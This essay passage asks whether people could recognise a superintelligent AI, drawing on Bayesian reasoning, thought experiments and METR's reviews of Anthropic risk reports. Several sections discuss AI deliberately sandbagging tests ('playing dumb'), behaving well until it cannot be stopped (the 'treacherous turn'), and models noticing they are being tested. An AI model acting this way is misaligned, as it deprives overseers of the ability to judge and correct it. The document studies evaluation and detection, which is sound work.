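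Rice's theorem also applies to much simpler abilities. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program adds whole numbers correctly, but engineers have proved that particular adding programs are correct by writing them to be easy to analyse. Nobody writes large language models that way, so proving what one can do may well be impossible in practice, but this does not follow from the theorem.

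An observer usually wants to know what a machine can do in a limited time, and Rice's theorem does not rule out learning this by testing. To find out whether a program will win a particular game of chess within an hour, she can run it for an hour and look at the board. She cannot test every position this way, so she still lacks the certainty that the theorem rules out, but she can become more confident with each game, as she would with a human player.

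The theorem also does not depend on the judge being less intelligent than the machine. A superintelligence that works by computation cannot have a perfect checker either, even for programs much less capable than itself. The theorem therefore gives no special reason to think that a lesser mind cannot recognise a greater one.

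## Whether a superintelligence could go unnoticed

People can't judge a superintelligence by its results if it produces none. They could tell how strong AlphaGo was because it played Go, and they could check the proofs of late 2026 because companies published them.

A large effect can reveal an intelligence, but the absence of effects shows little unless the machine had the means, the opportunity and a reason to produce them. A grandmaster with no board, no opponent or no wish to win looks just like someone who can't play chess. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, uses a similar list for a different purpose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which considers whether agents inside AI companies have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

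### How much silence counts

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. To update the odds that a machine is superintelligent after a period of silence, an observer calculates

new odds = old odds × (chance of silence if it is superintelligent ÷ chance of silence if it is not).

Suppose a company keeps a machine in its basement, and an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is superintelligent. For a year she sees only effects that an ordinary machine could have produced. This was practically certain if the machine is ordinary, so whether, and how far, she should lower her estimate depends on how likely it was if the machine is superintelligent.

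If the company never connected the machine to anything and never read its output, a superintelligence would have, say, a 99 per cent chance of leaving no visible effect. Seeing no effect would then lower the probability that the machine is superintelligent only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

If the company instead trained the machine to solve hard problems in medicine and mathematics, gave it such problems every day and published whatever it found, a superintelligence might have only a 2 per cent chance of going a year without a remarkable result. After a year without one, the probability that the machine is a superintelligence would fall from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

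Even with the unconnected machine, a visible effect could be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a cure for a disease came out of the basement, and the chance of this was 1 per cent if the machine was superintelligent and one in a million if it was ordinary. The cure would multiply the odds of a superintelligence by 10,000, to about 1,100 to 1. A year with no visible effect would have lowered them by 1 per cent.

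A lack of observed effects is also evidence against a superintelligence only to the extent that somebody would have noticed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of records from its models' tests missed a serious incident. A far wider search found that incident again, along with the three Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. The wider search was much better evidence that no others remained, because it covered more and found every known incident. It would be weaker evidence against an incident that left a different kind of trace.

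### A white cube on the Moon

A mind might have no visible effects because nothing connects it to the outside world. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) imagines that people find a featureless white cube on the Moon. Its internal heat follows a distinctive pattern, but the cube does nothing that anyone could call purposeful. They bring it back to Earth, and the discovery then goes through three stages.

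1. Scientists find that they can understand the activity inside the cube as a computation.
2. After much study, they interpret it as two connected processes. One simulates a world of objects with its own physics. The other controls one of those objects, which makes it an agent living in that world.
3. Engineers work out how to add another object to the simulated world and control it from outside, so that a person can meet the agent.

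Shanahan calls this "engineering an encounter". He is writing about consciousness, and he does not think the encounter would settle whether the agent is conscious. It would only put people in the position of a diver in the water with an octopus. It would tell them much more about the agent's intelligence, because they could block its path, move whatever it was looking for and give it problems it had never faced.

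The third stage checks that the scientists' translation did not put the agent there, much as a translator could read chess moves into a storm. This works only if the scientists settle on a translation before they add the new object. If the agent then walks round the object and the same translation still makes sense of what happens, the translators did not supply the cleverness. A translation invented for the storm would stop making sense almost at once.

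The cube's heat gave the scientists a reason to look inside, and its shape would make anyone suspect a builder. The same computation in an ordinary-looking lump of lunar rock would probably go unnoticed. Shanahan admits that his story is fanciful in other ways too. For instance, it assumes that the agent lives at roughly the same speed as people, which even plants do not.

He also argues that if a thing's behaviour remained completely unintelligible, there would be no hidden fact about whether it was conscious. A strictly response-dependent view of intelligence implies the same about whether it was intelligent. But the agent in the cube could navigate its own world before anyone decoded it, and the decoding only let people see this. Behaviour can also succeed while it is unintelligible to observers, as the experts watching move 37 found.

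Isolation might well keep an alien mind from being noticed, but it is unlikely to hide a machine on Earth. The machine's builders know where it is and pay for its electricity, and they can connect a screen to see what it is doing.

### What an ant could notice

People might also see the effects of a superintelligence but lack the concepts to recognise them. Examples are hard to give, because nobody can describe an idea that no human could have. In 2025, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer avoided this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who serve ants. He wanted to know whether people could sensibly instruct a superintelligence, but his story is just as useful for asking what a lesser mind could observe.

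Conitzer tells the story through the memoirs of several imaginary humans. In one memoir, humans with spears kill the anteaters that attack a colony. In another, humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies, because they find killing anteaters so satisfying. The ants have no concept of a farm, so nobody could explain to them what was happening. Other humans study the fungus that is wiping the ants out. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease. In a later memoir, laboratories cover Mars, and their scientists all work to keep the ants safe, but the ants don't know what a planet is.

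An ant in these stories could sense the food and perhaps the dead anteater. It might respond to a sudden increase in anteaters, but it would not connect this with humans. It would sense no effect from the laboratories on Mars. Human intelligence would therefore affect most of the ant's life, but the ant would not recognise it as intelligence.

Whether people would be equally helpless depends on why the ant fails. It lacks the concept of a farm, but it also keeps no records and cannot ask what would have happened otherwise. People can do both without understanding a cause. An ant that could count might notice that colonies near humans survived the fungus ten times as often as other colonies. It might then suspect that humans had something to do with it, even if it never learned what a fungicide was.

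Conitzer thinks quantum physics may be close to the limit of what humans can comprehend, since a century of work has done little to make it intuitive. This is a fair example, but physicists can still test the theory's predictions with great precision, just as mathematicians could accept AI proofs before they understood them.

Conitzer doubts that AI would stop just above the human level, but he doesn't assume that it will be as far above people as people are above ants. He finds it more realistic to worry about machines that are vastly superior in some respects and still inferior in others. Such a machine would be easier to notice if its superior abilities included things that people already do and measure.

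The anteater farms suggest a more worrying possibility, that observers might mistake the effects of a superintelligence for nature. Ants born after the farms opened would think it normal to meet so many anteaters. Likewise, a colony in a garden that somebody waters every dry summer would never learn what a drought was. An observer who looks for improbable outcomes will miss an intelligence that has already shaped her idea of what is probable. This differs from Wolfram's claim that alien intelligence is all around us, because in the garden example an intelligent being really is causing what the ants take for nature.

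People are well placed to notice a superintelligent machine they built recently, because they have records of the world from before it existed. They would have no such records for an alien intelligence that had been at work for a billion years. They could only compare places it had reached with any places it had not.

### Playing dumb

A machine might also hide its intelligence deliberately. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered the proposal to keep a new AI in a controlled environment, test it many times and release it only if it behaves well. He answered that an AI with hostile aims might behave well until people could no longer stop it, which he called the "treacherous turn". It might also conceal some of its abilities by doing badly on difficult tests, in which case it could be a superintelligence that nobody recognised. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical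 Theists and Why it Matters*, called these strategies "playing nice" and "playing dumb".

Danaher compared Bostrom's answer with *sceptical theism*, a position in the philosophy of religion. One common argument against the existence of God is that suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, probably is pointless, and a good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little about good and evil to judge whether suffering is pointless, and that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Similarly, when an observer tries to infer what a machine is like from what it seems to be like, Bostrom replies that a much greater mind may have plans she cannot see.

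This kind of reply can have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose someone walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. She should obviously free the child and call an ambulance. But critics of sceptical theism point out that if she has no idea which suffering serves a greater good, she has no idea whether she should help.

Danaher argued that if a machine's good conduct is never evidence that it is safe, and its failures are never evidence that it is weak, nobody can learn about it by using it. He asked whether IBM's quiz-playing program Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be far more intelligent than it seemed and waiting for its chance.

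He saw two possible responses and did not choose between them. The first is to treat the suspicion about Watson as absurd and conclude that Bostrom's argument must go too far. On this view, the argument resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is also logically sound but which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The second is to accept the argument and conclude that people should worry even more than Bostrom did and stop developing AI altogether.

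Bayes' rule allows a position between these. The machine that spent a year on hard problems began with a 10 per cent chance of being superintelligent. Suppose that one superintelligence in five would hide its ability and that the other four would certainly have produced something remarkable in that time. A year without remarkable results then reduces the probability to about 2.2 per cent, so the machine's ordinary performance is useful evidence. More tests of the same kind would not reduce the probability further, because a superintelligence that hid its ability in the first year would go on hiding it.

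The floor depends on how likely a superintelligence is to hide, which nobody can learn just by watching well-behaved machines. Other evidence is needed to estimate that probability, or to show that a superintelligence was unlikely from the start. Watson is an easy case because its engineers knew how they had built it and had no reason to think it could plan. Engineers understand language models much less well, but they can compare them with a long series of earlier models. If each model was somewhat better than the last, a huge hidden leap would be surprising. Weaker models should also have been worse at hiding, so some of their attempts should have been discovered. Bostrom anticipated part of this argument and warned that there might be only a brief period between when a machine first thinks of deceiving people and when it succeeds in hiding this.

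A machine can also seem better than it is without planning anything. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report their models' results on tests of alignment, roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend. She says it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Tests as lower bounds

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails may have misread the question, run out of time or not done its best. Testers therefore need a further argument before they can say that a model is no better than its score.

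Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not set a bound from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended task, choose poorly what to measure. Such mistakes are more informative than a low score alone because they suggest why the model would fail at longer work.

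When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, that September, it relied mainly on evidence other than its own tests. This included the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and the trend across earlier models. To seem much weaker than it was, the model would have had to mislead people in many settings. But Anthropic supplied most of the information, so these sources were not independent of one another.

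### Why METR judged the risk to be low

The question became practical in August 2026, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers of its own models. One of these dangers is misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. The *Risk Report* begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists, among the limitations of the case, that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

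In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and Anthropic's safeguards and training counted for much less. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

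This judgement assumes that people can judge a machine's ability from evidence. If a weak model and a superintelligence looked the same from outside, "it is not capable enough" would reassure nobody. The sceptic could answer that METR was wrong to feel reassured, and Jurkovic and colleagues did work only from Anthropic's own account. But they had a good reason to trust evidence about ability more than evidence about aims. Developers train models to succeed at difficult tasks and customers pay for that success, so a capable model is constantly given chances to show its ability. A model with unwanted aims might work just as a model without them would for years. The absence of visible signs is therefore fairly strong evidence against great ability, but much weaker evidence against a hidden aim.

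METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because models may have realised that they were being tested. If a badly behaved model is as likely to pass such a test as a well-behaved one, a pass is no evidence that the model is well behaved.

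Limited ability also provides less reassurance as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied on it for a much weaker model, Claude Opus 4. By November 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much reassurance it still provided. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data, again found that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. The two organisations disagreed about whether the models had crossed that threshold, but both treated the evidence as ruling out some levels of ability.
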